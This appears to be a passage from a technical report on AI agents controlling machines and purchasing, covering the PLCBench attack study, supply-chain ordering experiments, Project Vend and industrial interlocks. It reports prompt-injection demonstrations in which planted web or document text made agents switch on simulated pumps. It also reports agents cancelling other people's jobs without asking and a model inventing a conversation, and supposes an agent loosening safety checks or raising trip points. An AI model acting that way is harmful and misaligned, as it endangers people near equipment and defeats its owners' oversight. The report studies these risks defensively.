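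The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time such an attack takes. They believe the attackers are probably scouting sites and testing methods to prepare for later disruption. The advisory lists injuries and damaged equipment as possible consequences but reports no cases of either.

An attacker who gets into a controller may still fail to control the plant. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents network access to four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), each connected in turn to four simulated processes, such as a heated tank. An agent had up to an hour and 100 actions to push the process into a harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds. Agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31.3%). GPT-5.5, the best of the five models, succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs.

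Most unsuccessful runs failed at one of two stages. In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that the process used but couldn't hold the harmful state, often because the control program counteracted the change. Write access alone was therefore often not enough, though the best model usually overcame both obstacles. The researchers used real controllers but deliberately left them writable, with no operators there to intervene. They didn't test the defences they recommend, and keeping a simulated tank at a harmful level for 30 seconds doesn't show that real equipment would break.

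This threat exists without an agent, but connecting one to a plant adds the risk that someone will turn the agent against its owner. The US agencies advise operators to make their controllers unreachable from the internet. That would block many direct attackers, but it wouldn't stop a planted instruction that the owner's agent picks up from a web page or a supplier's document.

The evidence for this in industry comes from small demonstrations. *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) used an open-source MCP server to connect an AI application to a mock-up of a Siemens supervision system. Hidden instructions made the model operate the mock-up without the user intending it. In a November follow-up, veganmosfet (2025) had an agent fetch a web page containing a planted instruction to switch on a simulated pump, and none of the models tested resisted it. Those models are now at least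 a year old, and neither demonstration involved a real plant.

An owner's agent may also avoid the obstacles that stopped many of the agents in *PLCBench*. It already has working tools for communicating with the controller. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the four manufacturers' interfaces with one shared protocol on simulated controllers, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs and reached the harmful state in 30. In a separate test on two of the real controllers, more detailed process data raised the success rate after such a change from 44.2% to 64.0%. An agent that helps run a plant would normally have that data.

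It is less clear whether a planted instruction could control an agent for long enough. GPT-5.5's successful runs in *PLCBench* took a median of 38 actions, and in that time the agent might return to its owner's task or someone might notice. Interruption is less of an obstacle to switching on a pump, which takes only one action.

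## Ordering agents: physical effects without touching a machine

An agent that can't reach any machine's controller can still set machines running by buying things. If the person who needs the bracket has no printer, an agent can upload the design to a print service, accept the price and pay. The service's software queues the file, and some hours later a printer in another city starts heating, although the agent never sent a temperature or a line of G-code. Kiln, for example, can send a job to an outside print service as well as to the owner's own machine.

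Larger orders work the same way, with more steps. A purchase order often reaches the supplier as a structured message that software can process without a clerk. If the goods are in stock, the warehouse system issues a dispatch instruction listing what a person or robot should fetch and which lorry to load. If they aren't, planning software adds them to the production schedule, which sets what each machine makes and when. The software may also order raw material from another supplier, so one message can start work at several companies.

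Trained people usually work near these machines, and the operator of a milling machine can stop it if a clamp is in the way. But the operator can't tell whether the customer needed 40 brackets or 400, so the quantity may go unchecked even when someone supervises every machine in the chain.

### From recommending an order to releasing it

Planning software has recommended orders for decades. A buyer reviews the list, changes some quantities and releases the orders to the suppliers. With automatic release, the software sends the orders itself. It may use the same forecast and order the same quantities, but no buyer reviews them first.

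Automatic release of orders has probably gone furthest in restocking. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026) reports that software from Atomic, a Boston startup, places daily purchase orders for hundreds of DashMarts, DoorDash's own convenience stores. Employees handle the exceptions that the software flags, which saves a lot of work but depends on the software to recognize which orders are unusual. If it mistakes a one-week promotion for a lasting rise in demand and flags nothing, the order goes out without human review.

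The other steps are automated less consistently. Manufacturing services such as Xometry and Protolabs automatically quote prices for machined parts from an uploaded design. Walmart began using a chatbot to negotiate terms with some of its suppliers in 2021. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods with each other, and one that was allowed to buy a single item under $5 offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Production scheduling systems often still only make recommendations, as at Siemens' Erlangen factory, but the transport agent in NVIDIA's factory blueprint can dispatch a robot.

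### Why orders vary more than demand

Even a purchasing program that makes no mistakes can give its supplier a distorted picture of demand. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more. They called this the bullwhip effect.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated a minimum size for the effect. The steps appear in a related book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. A shop estimates average demand from sales $D$ in the last $p$ periods:

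$$\hat\mu_t = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} D_{t-i}$$

An order takes $L$ periods to arrive, so the shop aims to have $L\hat\mu_t$ units in stock or on the way. Each order $q_t$ replaces what customers bought and adds any change in that target:

$$q_t = D_{t-1} + L(\hat\mu_t - \hat\mu_{t-1})$$

When the average moves forward by one period, it gains the newest sales figure and loses the oldest, so it changes by $(D_{t-1} - D_{t-p-1})/p$. Substituting this gives:

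$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}$$

If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of the order is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients. A shop that also keeps a safety stock, and adjusts it to recent forecast errors, can only add to this variance. The result is therefore a lower bound:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{orders})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{demand})} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

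With a lead time of two weeks and a five-week average, the ratio is at least 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. For instance, a shop that normally sells 100 units a week and once sells 150 will order 170 units. Five weeks later, when the busy week drops out of the average, it will order only 80.

The bound assumes a fixed lead time and sales that are independent from week to week. Positively correlated sales reduce the effect. The bound also assumes that the shop can return surplus stock for free, though simulations suggest this matters little. The amplification comes from updating the forecast, so a shop with a fixed target would pass demand on unchanged. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five lowers the bound to 1.22. An agent that reacts strongly to each day's sales behaves more like a shop that averages over a very short period.

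The effect compounds when the shop's supplier forecasts from the shop's orders, its own supplier forecasts from those, and so on. If no company sees the customers' actual purchases, the ratios multiply. If the shop shares its sales figures, every company can forecast from real demand, and the formula stays the same except that $L$ becomes the sum of the lead times up to that company. For a two-week lead time at each stage and a five-week average:

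| Position in the chain | Minimum ratio when each company sees only incoming orders | Ratio when all companies see customer sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Second company | 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Third company | 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Fourth company | 20.2 | 9.32 |

A variance ratio of 20.2 means the fourth company's orders vary about four and a half times as widely as customers' purchases. Sharing sales data cuts that ratio by more than half, but orders still vary more at every stage.

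### When many buyers use the same model

Adding more shops doesn't by itself make the forecasting effect worse. Chen and colleagues derived the same bound for the combined orders of many retailers, relative to their combined demand. But purchasing agents also make errors of their own, and a supplier with many customers normally relies on such errors cancelling out. If $n$ buyers each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two buyers' errors have correlation $\rho$, then:

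$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total error}) = n\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

Suppose 100 buyers each misjudge their orders by about 10 units. The supplier's total is typically off by 100 units if the errors are independent and by 1,000 if they are identical. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the buyers' errors raises the typical error in the total to about 456 units.

The correlation between real purchasing agents' choices is unknown, but agents built on one model can behave very similarly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had to divide themselves between options to complete jobs. In one test, they saw the same record of an earlier success, and every agent chose the same option in all 24 runs. The same input gave each agent the same odds, so they didn't need to copy each other. A shortage notice might similarly send every purchasing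 agent to the same backup supplier. The study also tested giving each agent a private random number that directed some of them to other options.

Agents may also handle a shared supplier's capacity badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that served different people and drew on one limited resource, though not in supply chains. In one test, each agent had jobs to run from a common computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent acting for everyone. As teams grew, fewer agents did anything, and some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

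A priority rule helped in a related test, where agents competed to get software changes finished before a deadline. When every agent knew the priority order and a lead agent dropped the last item, teams reached 97% of the best value, slightly more than the single agent. A factory whose customers all use agents could probably benefit from publishing how it allocates scarce machine time, though the test didn't cover that.

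### Language models in the beer game

The beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, lets researchers compare ordering decisions under controlled conditions. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide only how much to order. They can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The team pays for the stock it holds and for the orders it can't fill on time. People often do badly because they order more without fully counting the goods they have ordered but not yet received.

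In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared them with more than 100 students. Costs were about twice the students' with GPT-4o mini, an old model, but 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini and 77% lower with the small model Qwen-3 4B. With measures such as shared sales data and a spending limit, the largest reduction was 80%.

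Some games cost far more than those averages. Over 30 identical games, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst one. Orders differed more between runs at each step up the chain, and the differences tended to grow over time. This happened even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents created the variation themselves. Asking a model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, which suggests that it had no consistent ordering method.

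Training one model on the costs of all four companies lowered Qwen's average from 1,585 to 952 and its worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. But training a separate model for each company on that company's own costs gave worse results than no training. That is discouraging for real supply chains, where companies have good reasons to keep their costs secret.

A few games are weak evidence about how a model behaves. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) ran a similar four-company game with three small models and repeated some games with the same customer demand. In one pair of GPT-6 Luna games, the variance ratio at the far end of the chain was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. Still, all three models amplified swings in demand, largely by ordering in bursts. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although the game charged nothing for placing an order.

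#### Reacting to a storm warning

Newer models still overreact to bad news. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, added a port to the beer game. On day 11 a warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the port, and on day 15 a forecast raised or lowered that chance. The researchers compared four models with a fixed ordering formula and with a rule estimated from human players, both of which added a buffer equal to the expected shortage:

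| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Extra units ordered when the forecast worsened | Change in average cost caused by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 593 | 14.0 | −2 |
| Human-like rule | 1,284 | 8.6 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 12.5 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 25.7 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 46.8 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 33.1 | +169 |

In normal weather, every model had lower costs than the human-like rule but higher costs than the formula. Beating students at the beer game is therefore a fairly low bar, since a simple formula does better. However, the researchers had tuned the formula to this particular demand more exactly than a real company could.

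None of the models benefited from the warnings on average, even when the port did close. Sol, Opus and Sonnet also stocked up at the retailer and the wholesaler, which don't receive goods directly through the port. Each model faced just ten patterns of demand, so only the cost increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically clear. All four models also ran with low reasoning effort. These limits make the experiment less useful for choosing a model than for showing that a warning can make agents buy too much.

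### Project Vend and the shops that followed

Agents making real purchases have made mistakes that cannot occur in the beer game. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7, now long out of date, ran for about a month in early 2025. The model chose the products, set prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, acted as the wholesaler and filled the shelves.

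The shop lost money, most steeply when the model bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than they had cost. The model's instructions said that storage could hold about 30 of each product and that it should not order "excessively" more, but nothing enforced this. The model also invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. Anthropic warned that such episodes could have cascading effects if many agents built on similar models failed for similar reasons.

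A later report under the same name, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The agent still could not make payments, so a person checked every purchase.

Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which helped much less. The manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. The company noted that the manager had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

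Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of shops and cafés. A lead agent runs each business and sub-agents handle tasks such as procurement, according to Fortune (2026). At Andon Market in San Francisco, the agent received a $100,000 budget and a corporate credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. One agent ordered too many candles for its store (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

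The Gemini-based agent at a Stockholm café had $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suspected that earlier orders were no longer in the text the model could see. If so, the agent was making a more extreme version of the beer-game players' mistake, because it had no memory of some goods that were on their way.

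Some orders also did not suit the café's equipment. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post saying that the agent bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. The agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

### Slower harms, spread more widely

A wrong order usually takes days to cause harm, which leaves more time to notice it than a wrong nozzle temperature, which can start a fire in one room within minutes. Most ordering mistakes also cost only money, such as when a shop has to discount surplus candles or bread spoils, though the same mistake with vaccines would be much worse.

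Shortages can be more dangerous, and they may affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. Joo and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which language-model buyers in a simulated drug supply chain received early alerts of a possible shortage. The alerts more than doubled stockpiling while total supply hardly changed, so some buyers' hoarding left less for others. A hospital that ran out would find no single wrong command in its records, because each order might have looked prudent.

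Too much stock can also become a physical hazard. Pallets may block a fire exit, and a room that is safe with one drum of solvent may not be safe with ten. A heater's power limits how hot a printer's nozzle can get, but nothing physical limits how much an agent can order until the storeroom is full, and suppliers will usually sell more.

### What can take the place of an interlock

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a dangerous action when a physical condition isn't met, whatever the commanding software does. On many machines it can cut the power. Purchasing has no equivalent shutoff, because blocking every order eventually empties the shelves. In Amar's first round of games, the software recorded a failed call to the model as an order of zero, which happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. A real supplier would have read those failures as a fall in demand. A blocked or missing order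 should therefore go to a person for review.

Order caps are the simplest protection. When Long and colleagues limited total spending to twice the value of customer demand, Qwen's average cost fell by 22% and the cost of its worst game fell by 45%. Elsewhere they report only a 3% saving from a budget limit on the same model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A cap that is too tight stops an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

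Money is often the wrong thing to cap. Three thousand gloves cost little compared with a $21,000 budget, and an agent can stay below a limit on single orders by placing several. A better rule counts stock on site $s$, goods already on order $o$ and the new order $q$ together:

$$s + o + q \le S_{\max}$$

This also catches duplicate orders and orders no longer in the agent's memory, provided the figures come from the warehouse's records and not the agent's notes.

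A cancellation window lets people undo an order only if it stays open until better information arrives. Agents in the typhoon experiment couldn't cancel. Even if they could have cancelled until the goods shipped, a well-stocked supplier would already have sent the orders from days 11 and 12 when the forecast changed on day 15. For a custom part, the window effectively closes when the machine starts cutting. Free cancellation also doesn't remove the bullwhip effect, since the bound of 2.12 already assumes that the shop can return its surplus for free.

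A supplier can also ask the customer to confirm an unusual order before starting work. The supplier knows what similar customers buy and might well question 3,000 gloves for a small café, although it profits from the sale. The onion contract suggests that confirmation helps much less if the supplier's agent and the buyer's agent run on the same model. Confirmation works best for rare orders, such as those more than three times the usual size, because people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading the requests.

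For hazardous materials, the limit should depend on where they will be stored. Suppose a workshop washes resin prints in isopropyl alcohol, which is highly flammable. US workplace rules allow at most 60 gallons (227 litres) of such a liquid in one storage cabinet. The workshop's cabinet already contains 120 litres, another 80 are on the way, and an agent finds a discount on 80 more. Neither order is large by itself, but both would bring the total to 280 litres. Software that applied the stock rule above would refuse the second order. If the software failed, an employee at the loading bay could still refuse the delivery, but the driver would then have to take 80 litres of flammable liquid somewhere else.

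## Interlocks: protection that does not depend on the AI

A microwave oven stops heating when someone opens its door. Switches in the latch break the electrical circuit, and no command from a person, an app or an agent can restart the heating until someone shuts the door. These switches form an interlock, which stops a machine from running unless a physical condition is met, whatever its software commands. Opening the door puts the oven in its safe state, the condition a machine goes to when something fails. For most heaters and motors, the safe state is off.

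A door switch works the same way whether a command arrives late, comes from a planted instruction or results from an agent's poor judgement, so its designer didn't have to anticipate any of these problems. Almost all the evidence on how well interlocks work comes from ordinary automation, which used them long before language models existed.

### How interlocks differ from alarms and limits

People sometimes use the word "interlock" for other kinds of protection, which depend on different things:

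| Protection | What triggers it | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A measurement crosses a threshold | Alerts a person | Someone who notices and acts in time |
| Software limit | A command asks for a value outside a range | Refuses or reduces the value | The software that enforces it and whoever can edit that software |
| Emergency stop | A person presses a button | Stops the machine | Someone who is present and sees the danger |
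| Interlock | A physical condition is not met | Prevents or stops the action | Its own sensor and switch |
| Safety instrumented system | A measurement in a plant crosses a trip point | Brings the plant to a safe state | Separate sensors, logic and actuators |

An emergency stop is of little use during an overnight print, because nobody is there to press it. Refineries and chemical plants use large industrial interlocks called safety instrumented systems. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* explains that these systems play no part in daily operation but are always ready to shut the plant down.

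Several of these protections can guard the same equipment. *The tracking detector of the FASER experiment* (2021) describes a particle detector whose control software issues a warning when a module passes 30 °C and acts automatically above 31 °C. A separate hardware interlock acts if the surrounding frame passes 25 °C. The designers set the thresholds so that the software would normally act first. They checked the thresholds on a prototype by switching off every protection, stopping the cooling and leaving the power on. The frame took about nine minutes to reach the interlock's threshold.

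The FASER interlock protects against overheating, but it also acts if the frame reads below 5 °C. A disconnected sensor of this type gives an extremely cold reading, so with the lower threshold, a broken wire shuts the detector down instead of hiding a rise in temperature.

### Four examples

On many milling machines, a switch on the guard door cuts power to the motor when the door opens. The cutter can keep spinning after that, so some machines also lock the door until it has stopped. This interlock keeps people's hands away from the cutter, and the closed guard can stop flying fragments, but neither prevents the cutter from hitting a clamp that an operator has left in its path.

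A high-pressure trip protects a vessel against bursting. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* describes one on a drum that collects gas in an oil and gas facility. If more gas arrives than the compressor can recycle, the pressure rises. Three sensors measure it, and the trip opens a valve when at least two of them read too high, so one faulty sensor can neither set off the trip nor prevent it. If the trip fails, a bursting disc, which needs no electricity or software, should break under the pressure and release the gas.

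Desktop printers usually rely on their firmware to catch a loose temperature sensor. Marlin, a widely used open-source printer firmware, begins checking for one once the nozzle reaches its target temperature. If the reading then stays below the target by a set margin for a set time, typically 4 °C and 40 seconds, the firmware halts the printer. If the sensor fell out of a nozzle at 215 °C, Marlin would therefore stop the print in about a minute. The developer who wrote an early version of the check said that a friend's sensor had come loose.

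That check would miss a sensor that was already loose when heating began, because the reading would never reach the target. Marlin has another check for this, which halts the printer if the temperature rises too slowly. Smoothieware's *Temperature control options* describes a different firmware that halts the machine if the reading goes above a maximum or below a minimum. As in the FASER detector, the minimum catches a disconnected sensor.

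Firmware can turn a heater off only if the electronic switch that feeds it still works. *Relay heater safety*, a discussion on the Voron printer project's forum, warns that these switches often fail closed, meaning they keep conducting. The firmware could detect the fault and halt while the heated bed still received full power.

A thermal fuse covers that failure. It sits in series with the heater and melts at a set temperature, which breaks the circuit. *SSR failsafe*, a discussion on the forum of printer electronics maker Duet3D, advises attaching the fuse to the heater itself and not just to the bed, so that the fuse stays with the heater if the heater comes loose. The fuse has no settings or network connection, so an agent has nothing to change. However, the owner has to replace the fuse after it melts.

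### Whether an AI's mistake can disable an interlock

The argument for relying on interlocks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system may make mistakes that nobody foresaw.
2. The interlock shares no sensor, code or network with the AI system.
3. Therefore, the AI system's mistake cannot disable the interlock.

It is hard to dispute that AI systems make unforeseen mistakes. In LBJ-Bench, for example, an agent took care not to bump into a baby while putting medicine within the baby's reach. It is much easier to be wrong about whether an interlock is separate from the AI, because two devices can look separate on a diagram and still depend on the same thing.

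#### Shared parts and shared assumptions

Marlin's runaway check uses the same temperature sensor and processor as the heating control. The check is independent of a language model that only sends setpoints, but not of a fault in the printer's electronics. If the sensor always reads 20 °C too low, the controller overheats the nozzle by 20 °C and the check does not trigger.

Klipper printers have a similar runaway check, with settings in a configuration file. An agent that can edit the file could loosen the check while trying to stop false alarms. In the Voron discussion, one owner recommends a Wi-Fi relay as an extra cut-off and notes that it works with Home Assistant. But an agent with access to the relay through Home Assistant could switch the heater's power back on.

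A controller and an interlock are much more likely to be out of order together if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. Suppose each is out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out of order 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the figure rises to about 0.11%. IEC 61508, the functional safety standard from the international standards body for electrical technology (IEC, 2010), includes a method for estimating such common causes. The method covers hardware, so it can't estimate how often two pieces of software are based on the same misunderstanding.

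Running safety logic on separate hardware doesn't protect against a misunderstanding it shares with the control program. If a factory had one model write both, they could contain the same mistake, as a program and its checks did in *PLCWorld*.

#### The Triton attack

Someone who can edit an interlock's logic over a network can disable it without touching the machine. In 2017, attackers who did not use AI gained this kind of access at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved through the plant's office and industrial networks to its safety system, then installed malware known as Triton that gave them remote control of the safety controllers.

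The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the resulting US indictment, which alleges that the attackers designed Triton to let the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The FBI attributes the fault to bugs in the malware, so the controllers had a fault to detect only because the attackers had made a mistake.

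Each safety controller contained three processors running the same logic, which protects against a broken processor but not against an attacker who changes the logic in all three. A physical key switch that kept the controller out of "Program" mode could have helped more. SecurityWeek reported that Triton could deliver its payload only in that mode, and that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advised customers to use it only during configuration.

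The FBI also recommends an isolated network for safety systems, regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. Where other systems need data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a gateway that lets data out but nothing in. An AI system could read the safety system's measurements through such a gateway but not change a trip point. In more recent advice on attacks against ordinary industrial controllers, the FBI (2026) likewise tells operators of Rockwell Automation devices to put the physical mode switch in the run position.

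An agent could cause the same problem without being malicious. If an engineer asked it to reduce unnecessary shutdowns and it had access to the safety controller's programming software, it could raise the trip point. That would reduce shutdowns, but it would also let the equipment move further outside safe conditions before the controller stopped it.

#### Bypasses that stay on

Maintenance staff sometimes have to override an interlock, for instance to watch a mechanism move with its guard open or to test a pressure sensor without stopping the plant. If nobody removes the override afterwards, the interlock no longer protects anyone, even if it is independent of the AI.

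AI could make people more willing to leave a bypass on. If an optimiser calculates that the plant loses 12 hours of production a month to a certain trip, a manager has a new reason to bypass it. CISA names "safety-process bypasses" among the significant risks of adding AI to industrial control. A plant can reduce the danger by requiring a physical key for each bypass, showing it on the operators' screens and making it expire at the end of the shift.

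Interlocks can also fail without anyone noticing. A contributor to the Voron discussion points out that a backup relay might stick closed while the main switch still works, so the printer would behave normally and its owner would assume the backup was fine. Another suggests testing the relay by opening it, turning the heater on and checking that the temperature doesn't rise. Industrial plants run similar tests at regular intervals, and the test frequency is a major factor in engineers' calculations of an interlock's reliability.

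### How reliable an interlock has to be

IEC 61508 rates safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A safety function is one complete protective task, such as measuring pressure, determining that it is too high and opening a valve. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act.

The measure depends on how often demands occur. As Intertek (2026) explains, a function in low-demand mode may sit idle for years, so what matters is the average probability that it fails when needed. In high-demand mode, the standard uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The dividing line is one demand a year:

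| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

For a low-demand function, the frequency $H$ of the hazardous event is the demand rate $D$ multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

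$$H = D \times \mathrm{PFD}$$

Suppose a pressure trip faces 0.1 demands a year and has a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. The hazard then occurs 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. Now suppose an AI optimiser takes over the plant's setpoints and runs the process closer to its limits, where output is higher, so that the trip faces five demands a year. With the same trip, the hazard now occurs 0.025 times a year, or once in 40 years.

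At five demands a year, however, the low-demand rating no longer applies, and multiplying the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand overstates the risk. In an extreme example from King, this calculation gives two hazardous events a year for a trip that fails only once in 25 years. A hazardous event can happen only if the trip has failed, so such events can't happen more often than the trip fails.

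King uses a better formula for a simple trip without redundancy. Let $\lambda$ be its rate of dangerous failures and $T$ the time between tests. A failure stays hidden for half that interval on average, so $\mathrm{PFD} = \lambda T/2$. The hazard rate is:

$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

If technicians test the trip once a year, a PFD of 0.005 means $\lambda$ is 0.01 failures a year. At 0.1 demands a year, the formula gives a hazard rate of 0.00049 a year, almost the same as before. At five demands a year, it gives 0.0092, or about once in 109 years. That is far better than once in 40 years, but the optimiser has still made the hazard nearly 19 times as frequent.

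The trip's rating also drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1 because of how the AI runs the plant, even though the equipment is the same. A rate of 0.01 failures a year is about 0.0000011 an hour, which is just inside SIL 1 in the high-demand column.

An optimiser could cause the hazardous event more often than the rate the formula gives, because the formula is based on random demands. A failed trip no longer interrupts production when the pressure rises, so an optimiser that learns from output may raise the pressure further. In the worst case, every failure of the trip soon leads to the hazardous event, which would then occur 0.01 times a year.

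#### Redundancy and testing

A safety function that must act more often can require a different design. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, explain the rules in IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries. A SIL 2 function that faces at most one demand a year can consist of single components. Above that rate, it must keep working after one hardware fault, which generally means adding a second sensor or valve.

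The process standard also allows engineers to use either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them, though the choice can change the required SIL. King's gas drum faced about 22 demands a year, and the low-demand calculation called for SIL 2, although the high-demand calculation showed that SIL 1 was enough. In a similar example by Lundteigen and colleagues, the low-demand method required SIL 2 at ten demands a year and SIL 3 at 20.

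In that example, the low-demand method would also require about four tests a year if there were two demands a year, and about 36 if there were 20. Frequent testing wears out the equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest giving real demands some credit as tests, because a trip that has just worked has in effect passed one.

Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction at one demand a year "somewhat arbitrary". A plant doesn't suddenly become dangerous when it goes from 0.9 to 1.1 demands a year, but going from one demand in ten years to five a year matters much more. Before an AI optimiser goes live, the plant's engineers should estimate how often it will trigger each trip, then count the actual trips once it is running. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI. For the plant in this example,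 two trips in a year would be a sensible threshold.

### AI inside the safety function

Some of the most useful safety functions would be hard to build without AI, but an interlock that contains AI can't be independent of it. Existing standards were mostly written for conventional equipment and leave this conflict largely unresolved.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, had a major revision in 2025. It sets requirements for functions such as stopping a robot or limiting its speed when a person is near. These functions must be reliable whether a fixed program or a language model chooses the robot's movements. A factory that connects an agent to a robot arm therefore can't rely on the agent's judgement instead of the protective stop.

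The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes AI in a table of software techniques, where it marks AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That isn't a ban, but a developer who uses the technique has to justify it. More recent guidance is in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people and stops a robot
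- conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, such as a pressure trip on a plant with an AI optimiser
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions, such as a model that writes safety logic

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements for products. Its successor, TS 22440, will have a part titled "Requirements", along with guidance and worked examples. The part with examples was still a committee draft when its ISO/IEC comment period closed in April 2026. The proposed scope of the guidance includes how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, and the Triton attack shows why it needs to.

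#### Detecting people by camera

A light curtain, a common conventional safeguard, stops a machine when something breaks a row of light beams. It can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so a busy production line may stop needlessly many times a day. Workers who lose time to false stops have a motive to bypass the curtain. A camera with a trained model could ignore the pallet, recognise a person several metres away and slow the robot before they reach it. It could also protect people in open areas where a fence or curtain is impractical. Even if the camera is less reliable than the curtain, it may prevent more injuries if workers leave it on but bypass the curtain.

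The main objection is that it is hard to show how often such a detector fails. Manufacturers have decades of data on the few ways a switch can break, but a trained model can work perfectly for months and then miss someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or wearing a colour that matches the floor. Cameras with the same model will also tend to miss the same person, so two of them provide less protection than two independent sensors.

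Testing alone is a slow way to settle the question. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, testers need about three million hours without one. A thousand cameras could log those hours in about four months, but the result would apply only if the test sites resembled the places where the detector would work. If the model were retrained, the old hours would be much weaker evidence because it would be a different detector.

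CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require, and its guidance almost rules out language models for safety decisions. A small model trained only to detect people would suit these decisions much better than a general-purpose agent, since it has one task and a fixed type of output. Even so, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment of some self-learning safety components.

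How the camera-based detector connects to the robot matters as much as its accuracy. If the detector can only add stops to those of a conventional scanner, the scanner still protects anyone the detector misses, so the detector can't make the robot more dangerous unless people trust it and become careless. If the detector can cancel the scanner's stop because it has identified the obstacle as a pallet, a single wrong classification can injure someone. The commercial benefit comes from this riskier design, because it removes false stops. For now, a reasonable policy is to let learned detectors add stops freely but cancel them only where the robot is too slow and weak to cause serious injury.

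### Where interlocks are weak or missing

Engineers calculate the failure rates of industrial interlocks, and technicians test them. A cheap household appliance may have a thermostat and a thermal fuse that nobody checks after it leaves the factory. ISO 10218 doesn't cover consumer robots, and most owners have no practical way to find out how their devices fail.

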